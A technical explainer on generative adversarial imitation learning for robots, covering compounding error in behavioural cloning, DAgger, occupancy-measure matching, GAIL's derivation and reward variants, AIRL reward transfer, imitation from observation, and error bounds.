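# Generative adversarial imitation learning: distribution shift, compounding error and failures on robots

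## Why copying an expert's actions can fail over many steps

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a robot or simulated body to behave like an expert, using recordings of that expert. Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* to address a weakness of the simplest kind of imitation, which only copies the expert's action at each moment. A robot that copies this way makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. This is usually called compounding error. GAIL lets the learner practise and scores its behaviour with a classifier trained to distinguish it from the expert's.

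### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive down a hospital corridor to its charging dock. Ten times a second, its computer reads the sensors and sends a command to the motors. The state is the robot's situation at one of those moments (its position, heading and speed), and the action is the command. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. The environment is everything that determines the next state after an action, including the floor and the robot's own wheels. A reward is a number that scores a single step, such as one point for each step the robot spends in the middle of the corridor.

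A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task well. Here a nurse drives the robot to the dock with a joystick while the computer stores each state and the action taken in it. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give practical reasons for learning from such recordings. Showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing a reward that captures it, and a robot trained on a badly written reward may collect points in ways that nobody wanted. Free exploration by an untrained robot can also be expensive or unsafe.

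Behavioural cloning is the most direct use of the recordings. It adjusts the policy until its actions in the recorded states come close to the expert's. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a network to label photographs, and the robot does not have to move during training. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the technique to the late 1980s, when a system called ALVINN learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. *Pixel* (2026), a paper on a mobile robot with arms, describes behavioural cloning as a widely used approach to robot policy learning and lists compounding error over longer tasks among the difficulties that remain.

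Cloning's weakness is that it measures its error only in the states that the expert visited. Let ℓ(s, π) be the disagreement between policy π and the expert in state s. Cloning minimises the average of ℓ over those states, but the hospital cares about the average over the states that the robot will visit when it drives itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the usual approach ignores the difference between the two averages.

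A steering error changes what the corridor robot's camera sees a tenth of a second later, so the robot can reach states that differ from the nurse's. A photograph classifier does not have this problem, because mislabelling one picture does not affect which picture comes next. Testing the robot's policy on held-out recordings of the nurse will not expose the problem, since those recordings also contain only the nurse's states. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that practitioners often see a policy score well on held-out data and then do far worse when it runs.

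### What a 1% error costs

Say the cloned policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time in the states the nurse visited, and the drive takes 100 steps.

If each mistake affects only the step where it happens, the robot loses an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

Now suppose instead that the robot never recovers from its first mistake: it veers, touches the wall and stays there. Step t goes well only if the robot has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of lost steps is therefore

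100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^100) ≈ 100 − 62.8 ≈ 37.

The policy and its error rate on the nurse's states are the same in both cases. The loss rises from 1 step to 37 only because the consequences of a mistake have changed.

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps doubles the loss from harmless mistakes to 2 steps, but roughly triples the loss from unrecoverable ones to about 114 steps. The proportional increase is larger at a lower error rate. At 0.1% per step, the unrecoverable loss rises nearly fourfold, from about 4.9 steps to about 18.8. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) reflects this pattern in its bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert, which grows with the square of the task's length.

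Real tasks fall between these two cases, and where they fall depends a good deal on the robot. A wheeled robot that drifts ten centimetres can usually steer back. A legged robot has less room for error, and *Pixel* warns that small errors in predicted joint positions can break its balance or its footing. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that taking fresh observations while acting helps robots respond to deviations, but cannot guarantee that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

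A policy can also drift away from the expert's states without steering off course. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose policy receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking at one instant are nearly always braking at the next, so the policy learns to rely heavily on the previous action to predict the current one. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the next input, the policy brakes again, and the car stays stopped. Spencer and colleagues argue that this is the same mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's, made worse because each action feeds directly into the next input. Other researchers had attributed the problem to confusing correlations in the data with causes.

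### Three ways to respond

One remedy is to collect more demonstrations, or broader ones. This requires more of the expert's time or a way to extend existing recordings, but the learner doesn't need to practice. More recordings of the same kind may help very little. Ross and colleagues cloned a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off, and found that extra laps by the human did not reduce the falls. The laps were all much alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle instead of jumping it, because the expert (a planning program) always jumped from some distance away.

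Broader data can help more. A demonstrator can deliberately start the robot in a misaligned pose and record the correction. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, get a similar effect without new recordings. They perturb the robot's stored readings of its own body and train the policy so that only the later part of its planned motion has to rejoin the demonstration, which leaves the early part free for a correction. This made cloned policies more robust on 51 simulated manipulation tasks. Because the perturbation applies to the robot's own pose, it presumably helps less when the gripper has knocked over a cup. Gammelli and colleagues consider it impractical to gather data on every state a robot might encounter.

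A different remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the learner actually reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this. It first runs a cloned policy and records the states that policy reaches. The expert supplies the right action for each state, and DAgger adds these pairs to the existing dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. Later policies can therefore learn how to act in states that earlier ones reached by mistake.

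In the kart game, each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points. After 5 rounds the kart almost never left the track, and after 15 it never did. In Mario, the player's average distance reached about 3,000 units on stages some 4,200 to 4,300 units long. This was much farther than with cloning, which stopped improving as expert data accumulated. Both are games with simple controllers, so the results are only weak direct evidence about robots. They do isolate the cause, because expert data from states the learner visited helped where more data from states the expert visited had not.

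DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training. In the Mario experiment the expert was a program, so it could answer indefinitely. A human expert has to give the correct command for situations created by the policy's steering, often quickly and without feeling the command's effect. Spencer and colleagues call this impractical in many settings. Some variants reduce the expert's work by consulting the expert only when the policy's estimate of its confidence falls below a threshold.

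The remaining remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, from which GAIL descends. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish it from cloning by its concern with why the expert acts rather than how. It looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores better than the alternatives. The learner then practises against that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, trying actions, adding up the rewards that follow and shifting towards the actions that scored well. When the corridor robot drifts to the edge during practice, it collects poor rewards there until some trial happens to bring it back, so nobody has to tell it what the nurse would have done.

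GAIL therefore needs many trials in the environment but no further answers from the expert. Spencer and colleagues describe its requirements as a fixed set of demonstrations and access to the environment or a simulator of it. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), lists the burdens of running trials on a physical machine: they use time, equipment and energy, people must supervise and reset them, and a failure can damage something. These burdens are a strong reason to run the trials in simulation.

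Ho and Ermon argue that compounding error is not an issue for inverse reinforcement learning, because it learns a reward that ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting decisions one step at a time. The argument is good, but it assumes that the inferred reward gives sensible scores in states the expert never visited, and the recordings alone cannot determine those scores. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, point out that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Spencer and colleagues consider further questions to the expert unavoidable in the hardest problems, where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and the expert leaves some states unvisited.

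### Where a policy spends its time

GAIL needs a way to compare two policies that takes account of where they go. Ho and Ermon use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s_t = s) is the probability that it is in state s at step t. The discount γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later step. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the measure divides 100 discounted visits among the possible state-action pairs. Some authors multiply the measure by 1 − γ to make the total 1.

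A simplified corridor has three states: Centre, Edge and Wall. The robot starts in the Centre. Driving straight keeps it there, and a swerve takes it to the Edge. From the Edge it can steer back to the Centre or drive straight into the Wall, where it stays permanently. The nurse always drives straight, and so never leaves the Centre.

Two learners have cloned the nurse with a 1% error, so each swerves once in a hundred steps at the Centre. At the Edge, Learner A steers back. Learner B keeps driving straight, which is natural for a clone because every action in its training data was "straight". The visits to each state, summed over actions, are as follows.

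| Policy | Error on the expert's states | Centre | Edge | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner A | 1% | 99.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Learner B | 1% | 50.25 | 0.50 | 49.25 |

The figures follow from the balance rule that, in every occupancy measure, the visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states. For Learner B, flow into the Centre comes only from the Centre itself, on the 99% of steps without a swerve. Its visits x to the Centre therefore satisfy x = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × x, which gives x = 50.25.

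Cloning cannot distinguish A from B because their errors on the nurse's states are identical and the nurse's data contain no Edge. Their occupancy measures do differ, since B spends about half its discounted time against a wall that the nurse never touched. A learner that has to match the nurse's occupancy measure must either stop swerving or learn to return to the Centre quickly, and an exact match would keep it in the Centre throughout.

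The balance rule also shows why this kind of matching requires practice. The flow from one state to another depends on the floor and the wheels as well as on the policy, so a learner without a model of the environment has to run its policy to find out which states it reaches.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift, which many authors call covariate shift, is a mismatch between the data a policy was trained on and the data it meets in use. In the corridor example so far, the learner's own actions have caused the mismatch. The building has not changed, so a learner that copied the nurse's policy perfectly would cause no shift.

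The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. After the hospital waxes the floor, the same steering command produces a wider turn, and after a technician refits the camera slightly lower, the same position in the corridor yields a different image. Burnwal and colleagues list other everyday causes, including mechanical faults, a heavier load and a draining battery. Even a perfect copy of the nurse's old policy could fail in these conditions, because the old actions may no longer be right.

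GAIL addresses the distribution shift caused by the learner's own actions, but not the shift caused by a change in the environment. During training, the learner is scored in the states its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover when it drifts. But training on an unwaxed floor gives it no information about a waxed one. This distinction matters most when training happens in a simulator, because moving to a physical robot changes the environment. A policy that has learned to correct its own drift in simulation can still fall over on a real floor.

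## How generative adversarial imitation learning works

GAIL's classifier, called the discriminator, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert's recordings rather than the learner's practice. The policy, a second network, receives more reward for pairs the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's. Ho and Ermon derived this arrangement from inverse reinforcement learning, and their derivation shows what GAIL optimises and why a successful run leaves no usable reward.

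### From an inferred cost to a matched occupancy measure

The derivation uses a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with its sign reversed, so a good policy has a low total. Write E_π[c] for the average discounted cost of following policy π, and E_E[c] for the expert's. The starting point is an older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which chooses a cost function by solving

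maximise over c: [ minimum over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) ] − E_E[c].

The bracket is the score of the best possible policy for c, and the last term is the expert's cost under c. Making the difference large requires a cost function under which the expert does well and the alternatives do badly. H(π) is the causal entropy, the discounted total of −log π(a | s) along the policy's path. It is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. Including it gives every cost function a single best policy, whereas several might tie without it.

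A second step runs reinforcement learning on the chosen cost function to obtain a policy. The procedure is slow because evaluating the bracket for even one candidate cost function requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon ask why anyone should learn a cost function at all when the aim is only to imitate.

They first add a regulariser ψ(c), a convex penalty subtracted from the objective, because an unrestricted cost function can easily overfit a small set of recordings. Their Proposition 3.2 then states that inferring the penalised cost and optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as solving

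minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of learner and expert. The separate search for a cost has disappeared into ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = maximum over c of [ Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) c(s, a) − ψ(c) ].

A policy's total cost is the number of visits to each state-action pair times that pair's cost, added up over all pairs, so the sum in the conjugate is the learner's total cost minus the expert's. The conjugate is the largest value this difference can take over all cost functions, after subtracting the penalty ψ gives each one. The choice of ψ determines how much each mismatch between the two occupancy measures matters.

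The proof exchanges the order of two searches. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the best cost function, given that a policy will respond to it, while the new problem looks for the best policy, given that a cost function will expose its mismatches with the expert. Ho and Ermon rewrite both in terms of occupancy measures, which makes the objective convex in the learner's measure and concave in the cost. By a standard minimax theorem, the order then makes no difference. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of cost and policy in which neither can improve while the other stays fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost, and reinforcement learning on that cost finds the policy.

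This result assumes finite sets of states and actions and a search over every possible policy. It does not guarantee that two neural networks trained by small gradient steps will reach the saddle point, since the problem is no longer convex in the networks' weights.

The simplest regulariser is a constant, which has the same effect as no regulariser. The cost function can then penalise any mismatch without limit, so the only solution is an exact match, ρ_π = ρ_E. The costs are the dual variables of this matching problem, one for each constraint that the learner and expert visit a particular state-action pair equally often. This is why Ho and Ermon call inverse reinforcement learning the dual of occupancy matching.

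Even an exact match doesn't determine the whole policy. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that two policies with the same state-action occupancy measure must agree in every state they visit, but the result doesn't extend to states they never visit. The nurse in the corridor never reached the Edge, so a learner that matches her exactly could do anything there. This does no harm while the robot stays in the Centre, but the robot may act badly if a passing trolley knocks it into the Edge.

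### Why exact matching fails on a finite recording

The expert's true occupancy measure is unknown, and the learner has only a sample. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the smallest dataset for a simulated four-legged "ant" held four trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, with 111 numbers describing each state and 8 describing each action. Almost every possible pair therefore has a recorded frequency of zero. A learner that matched the sample exactly could never visit those pairs, including many that the expert would have visited in a longer recording. Exact matching would also impose one constraint for every possible pair, which is unmanageable in a large problem.

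Apprenticeship learning, an earlier family of methods, avoids this by allowing only costs built from a few hand-chosen features, such as the robot's sideways position and its speed. In one common version, the learner must match the expert's average for each feature. This scales well, but matching the averages may not produce expert behaviour if the features can't express what the expert cares about. For example, a robot that weaves evenly from side to side has the same average sideways position as one that drives straight.

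Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that would permit almost any cost function without demanding an exact match on the sample. They chose

ψ_GA(c) = E_E[g(c)], with g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x) for x < 0, and infinity otherwise.

All costs must be negative. For each expert pair, the penalty is lowest at a cost of −log 2, about −0.69. The penalty grows without limit as the cost approaches zero, and grows roughly in proportion to the cost's magnitude when the cost is very negative.

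The odd-looking formula makes sense once it goes into the conjugate. For each state-action pair, the expert's cost cancels:

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E (−c − log(1 − e^c)) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c).

Now write the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. The conjugate becomes

maximum over D of Σ [ ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) ].

This is the usual objective for training a binary classifier, which here separates the expert's pairs from the learner's. Finding the cost function that best distinguishes the learner from the expert is therefore the same as training a discriminator. D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. The original paper uses the opposite convention, with D high for the learner, so its cost log D corresponds to log(1 − D) here.

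Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives the best possible discriminator:

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

If the expert visits a state-action pair three times as often as the learner, D* is 0.75. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) point out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that the logit, log(D*/(1 − D*)), equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). A classifier trained only on samples can therefore estimate how much the two occupancy measures differ at each state-action pair.

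Putting D* back into the objective, with both measures scaled to total 1, leaves a constant, −2 log 2, plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), where m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2.

GAIL minimises D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learned policy and the expert, H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), where m is the average of the two measures. (Many textbooks halve this sum.) KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. D_JS is also zero only for an exact match, but unlike the penalty from a constant regulariser, it never becomes infinite. Its value for two measures with no overlap is 2 log 2, about 1.39.

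The formula alone does not solve the problem of finite data. In a continuous space, the learner will almost never exactly repeat a recorded state-action pair, so a sufficiently flexible discriminator could memorise the recordings and separate them perfectly from everything the learner does. GAIL therefore depends on the discriminator giving similar scores to similar pairs, a property that comes from the network and its training, not from the derivation.

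Ghasemipour and colleagues write behavioural cloning in the same notation, as minimising the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the states the expert visits. GAIL's divergence measures differences in the states they visit as well as in their actions.

### The training loop

GAIL is structured like a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a classifier, called the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real photographs. In GAIL, the policy is the generator. An image generator can improve by following the discriminator's gradient back through the image, but a policy's actions pass through the environment first, and the learner has no formula for how the floor and wheels respond. GAIL therefore uses the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning.

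1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step that raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), add up the discounted rewards that follow each action, and make actions with high totals more likely.

Adding up the rewards in the third step addresses compounding error. When Learner B from the corridor swerves and ends up against the wall, the swerve is only one unusual pair, but the low rewards at the wall count against both the swerve and the failure to steer back. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that their method has to find better actions by random exploration, whereas DAgger can ask the expert.

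GAIL updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the visited states. It uses TRPO because the estimated gradient is noisy, and a large step in the wrong direction could ruin the policy. Small steps also help because the discriminator is trained to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the expert's, and its scores may be wrong for a very different policy.

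The policy and the discriminator in these experiments were small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Most of the simulated walking and running tasks used 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million pairs, and the humanoid used 75 million. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward, so it reduces the need for demonstrations but not for interaction. They expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. They also set the entropy weight λ to zero on every task except one that involved reaching for a target, so most of their experiments did not use the entropy term that opens the derivation.

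### Three rewards from one discriminator

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides adversarial imitation into two steps, estimating the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π and turning that ratio into a reward. Three formulas are common for the second step, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a second nurse mostly keeps to the left of the corridor. Her robot spends 50% of its discounted time on the left, 30% in the middle and 20% on the right. The learner's current split is 10%, 30% and 60%. We treat each position as a single state-action pair to keep the arithmetic short. On the left, the best discriminator gives D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, and the values for the other positions are calculated the same way.

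| Position | Expert | Learner | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log(D/(1 − D)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.79 | −0.18 | 1.61 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.39 | −1.10 |

All three formulas rank the positions in the same order, so each gives the learner an incentive to move left, but they emphasize different positions.

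The original GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. It rises steeply where the expert goes more often than the learner and flattens towards zero where the learner goes too often. In the table, the reward differs by 1.10 between left and middle, but by only 0.41 between middle and right. This reward mainly attracts the learner to places it has visited too rarely.

The second formula, log D, is always negative and has the opposite emphasis. The gap is 0.51 between left and middle and 0.69 between middle and right, so this reward mainly drives the learner out of places it visits too much. Chirra and colleagues call this version "GAIL-heuristic", while Ghasemipour and colleagues give it as the reward of GAIL itself. Anyone comparing published results for "GAIL" therefore needs to check which formula was used, especially because the sign of the reward can encourage the learner to make episodes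 longer or shorter.

The third reward is the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), which equals the sum of the other two. It is positive where the expert goes more often, negative where the learner does, and zero where both go equally often. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this version. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that training with it minimises KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and that this objective also fits Ho and Ermon's framework with a different ψ.

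The choice of reward matters most when the learner is far from the expert. For two bad states, one with D = 0.01 and a worse one with D = 0.001, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.010 and 0.001, so the policy gains only 0.009 by moving from the worse state to the better one. With log D, the rewards are −4.6 and −6.9, so the same move gains 2.3.

### Why the final discriminator is not a reusable reward

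The rewards in the table describe how the expert differs from one particular learner, not what the nurse wants. If someone froze the discriminator and trained a new policy on −log(1 − D), the best policy would overshoot the nurse's behavior by driving on the left all the time. It would collect 1.79 per step, while a policy with the nurse's own 50–30–20 split would average only 1.16.

In normal training, the next discriminator update corrects this. If the learner is always on the left, D falls there to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33, and the reward falls to 0.41. In the middle and on the right, D approaches 1 and the reward becomes very large, which gives the learner a strong incentive to return. Each reward in GAIL is temporary and corrects the latest mismatch.

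When the learner matches the expert, ρ_E = ρ_π and D is 0.5 everywhere, so the three rewards become 0.69, −0.69 and 0 in every position. A constant reward gives the learner no reason to prefer the left of the corridor to the wall. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason, and *f-IRL* (2020) makes the same objection to several related methods.

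GAIL is still inverse reinforcement learning in the sense of Proposition 3.2, since its ideal policy is the one that would result from inferring a penalised cost and then optimising it. It is not inverse reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense of discovering what the expert was trying to achieve, because every policy is optimal under a flat reward, including the expert's.

When λ is positive, however, the entropy term pulls the learner slightly away from the expert, so the ideal discriminator is not completely flat. A real discriminator, trained on limited data and stopped at an arbitrary point, will also usually show some pattern. In both cases the pattern reflects a remaining difference between expert and learner, which is a poor guide for a robot in a new building.

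### Trying to recover a reward that transfers

With a reusable reward that captured the nurse's goal, a robot could practise again on the waxed floor. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn such a reward.

Demonstrations alone cannot settle the reward. For any function Φ of the state, replacing the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged. The added terms cancel along the path: the bonus for arriving in a state is taken back on leaving it, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. This is known as reward shaping. An expert following r and an expert following the shaped version would produce identical recordings.

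The ambiguity does no damage until the environment changes. At the right-hand Edge, the command "steer left" initially takes the robot back to the Centre, so a reward learned on state-action pairs may assign a high value to the command itself. If a technician then reverses the steering wiring, the same command takes the robot into the Wall but still receives a high reward. A reward for being in the Centre would remain correct. Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every version of the dynamics.

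AIRL begins by changing the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

The policy's own action probability, π(a | s), is known, so the formula uses it directly and training only has to learn f. As a result, f still reflects the expert's preferences after D has become flat. Suppose the expert steers left 90% of the time in some state and right 10%, and the learner has come to do the same. D is then 0.5 for both actions, as in GAIL. For D to be 0.5, exp(f) must equal π(a | s), so f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right.

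At this point f equals the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value under the best policy. Advantages depend on where actions lead, so f is still tied to the original floor and wheels. AIRL therefore splits it into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h has the form of reward shaping and can absorb shaping effects. g depends only on the state, and after training it is used as the reward in the new environment.

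Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant under several assumptions. The true reward must depend only on the state, which excludes tasks where the expert also tries to save motor effort. The environment must be deterministic. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and chains of these links must connect every state to every other. Training must reach its optimum, and the expert must be optimal in the maximum-entropy sense. They also prove a converse, that when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

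*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports two simulated transfer tests whose results agree with the theory, at least in direction. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved after training, blocking the old route. In the other, a four-legged ant trained to run forwards had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives the paper's mean scores over five runs, where higher is better.

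| What ran in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's old policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the form of the reward. In the maze, the state-only reward transferred almost perfectly, while the unrestricted reward failed. On the ant, the state-only reward produced a new crawling gait but scored well under half of what the true reward achieved. The comparison with GAIL is less even because only AIRL's policy was trained in the changed environment. A state-only reward can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task, the state-only version of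 AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state counterexample to the linking condition. From the middle state, the process stays put or moves to either of two end states, each with probability one third, and it never leaves an end state. All three states are linked, yet the true reward cannot be recovered. Likewise, if the robot's actions in the corridor don't affect its odds of ending up at the dock or stuck against the wall, its behaviour contains no evidence about which ending the expert prefers.

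Zhang and colleagues replace the linking condition with the requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the best policy. This means the process has only one set of states in which it can settle permanently. They concede that nobody can test this when the dynamics are unknown, but consider it easy to satisfy in practice. That seems optimistic for robot tasks that can end permanently in either success or failure.

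They also found that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm affects the recovered reward. Soft actor-critic, a popular method, adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective. According to their analysis, this leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the learned policy, and therefore on the original environment. They recommend recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation and using soft actor-critic only for retraining in the new environment.

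Even if every assumption holds, AIRL transfers only a reward. The robot still has to use that reward to learn the skill, by practising on the waxed floor or in an accurate simulation of it.

### When the expert's actions are missing

GAIL's discriminator needs the expert's actions, which many recordings do not contain. A video of a person walking, for example, shows positions and movements but no motor commands. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) adapts GAIL to such recordings by comparing transitions (pairs of consecutive states, s and s′) instead of state-action pairs.

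Comparing only single states would often fail to distinguish different behaviours. A robot that patrols a circular corridor clockwise and one that patrols it anticlockwise visit every position equally often, so a discriminator that sees one position at a time cannot tell them apart. A discriminator that sees transitions can, because transitions include the direction of movement. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game in which the learned policies match the expert's state frequencies exactly but earn far less reward, because they move between the states differently.

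The derivation follows Ho and Ermon's closely. The cost becomes a function c(s, s′), and the occupancy measure counts discounted visits to each transition:

ρ(s, s′) = Σ_a P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) × Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s).

The sum over a adds together all the actions that could have produced the same movement. With the same regulariser as before, and D again high for the expert, the objective is

minimise over π, maximum over D: E_E[log D(s, s′)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, s′))].

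The training loop is unchanged except for the discriminator's input. The learner's own actions are still available, so TRPO can update the policy as usual. Torabi and colleagues leave out the entropy term to simplify the analysis.

If two motor commands produce the same movement, policies that choose different ones have identical transition measures, so the method cannot determine which command the expert used. Torabi and colleagues accept this loss of information because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert, not to copy the expert's commands. That aim is reasonable for many robot tasks, but less so if one command uses far more energy or wears out a joint.

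They also built a version that works from images. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so the policy receives the last four greyscale frames and the discriminator receives three consecutive ones. This brings the method closer to learning from video, which was one of their motives, but their demonstrations came from a trained policy controlling the same simulated body as the learner. Learning from a video of a person is harder because a robot with shorter legs or weaker motors may be unable to reproduce the recorded transitions. The discriminator could then distinguish the robot from the person by their bodies, however well the robot performed the task.

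## Theorems on how imitation errors grow with task length

Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to avoid compounding error because it scores whole trajectories instead of single decisions, but their derivation does not bound how much reward the learner can lose in a long task. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives such a bound for GAIL and another for behavioural cloning.

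### Two bounds on the lost reward

Let V_E and V be the expected discounted reward of the expert and the learner, and let R_max be the largest size of the reward for one step. For cloning, the bound is

V_E − V ≤ 2√2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the KL divergence between the expert's and learner's action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. For GAIL it is

V_E − V ≤ 2√2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ),

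where ε is now the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, in the version that halves the sum.

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps and its square is 10,000. If √ε is 0.01 and R_max is 1, the cloning bound is 283 points and the GAIL bound is 2.8. With rewards between −1 and 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 points, so the cloning bound is uninformative here. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer, which multiplies the cloning bound by 100 and the GAIL bound by 10.

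Using the same ε in both formulas makes GAIL look better than it should, because ε stands for a different error in each. For example, learners A and B from the corridor both swerve on 1% of steps in the Centre, but A steers back from the Edge and B hits the wall. Suppose each step in the Centre is worth one point and γ is 0.99.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Action error on the expert's states (cloning's ε) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
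| Cloning bound on the loss | 2,835 | 2,835 |
| Occupancy mismatch (GAIL's ε) | 0.007 | 0.217 |
| GAIL bound on the loss | 23 | 132 |
| Actual loss | 1.0 | 49.7 |

B's small action error has already compounded into a large occupancy mismatch, so its ε in the GAIL formula is about thirty times A's. The GAIL bound is useful only if training makes that mismatch small. The bound holds for any policy, however it was trained, so it applies to A and B even though both are clones. Xu and colleagues add the condition that GAIL has optimised its objective properly, and do not claim that GAIL is better than cloning overall.

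### Where the extra factor comes from

The proofs use the total variation distance, TV, which is the share of visits that would have to move to make two occupancy measures equal. A policy's value is 1/(1 − γ) times its average reward per visit, so policies with similar occupancy measures have similar values:

V_E − V ≤ (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × TV(ρ_π, ρ_E).

GAIL's bound needs only this inequality and a standard conversion from Jensen-Shannon divergence to total variation, which produces the square root. Cloning controls the action error instead, so its bound needs a further inequality:

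TV(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × (average TV between the two action distributions on the expert's states).

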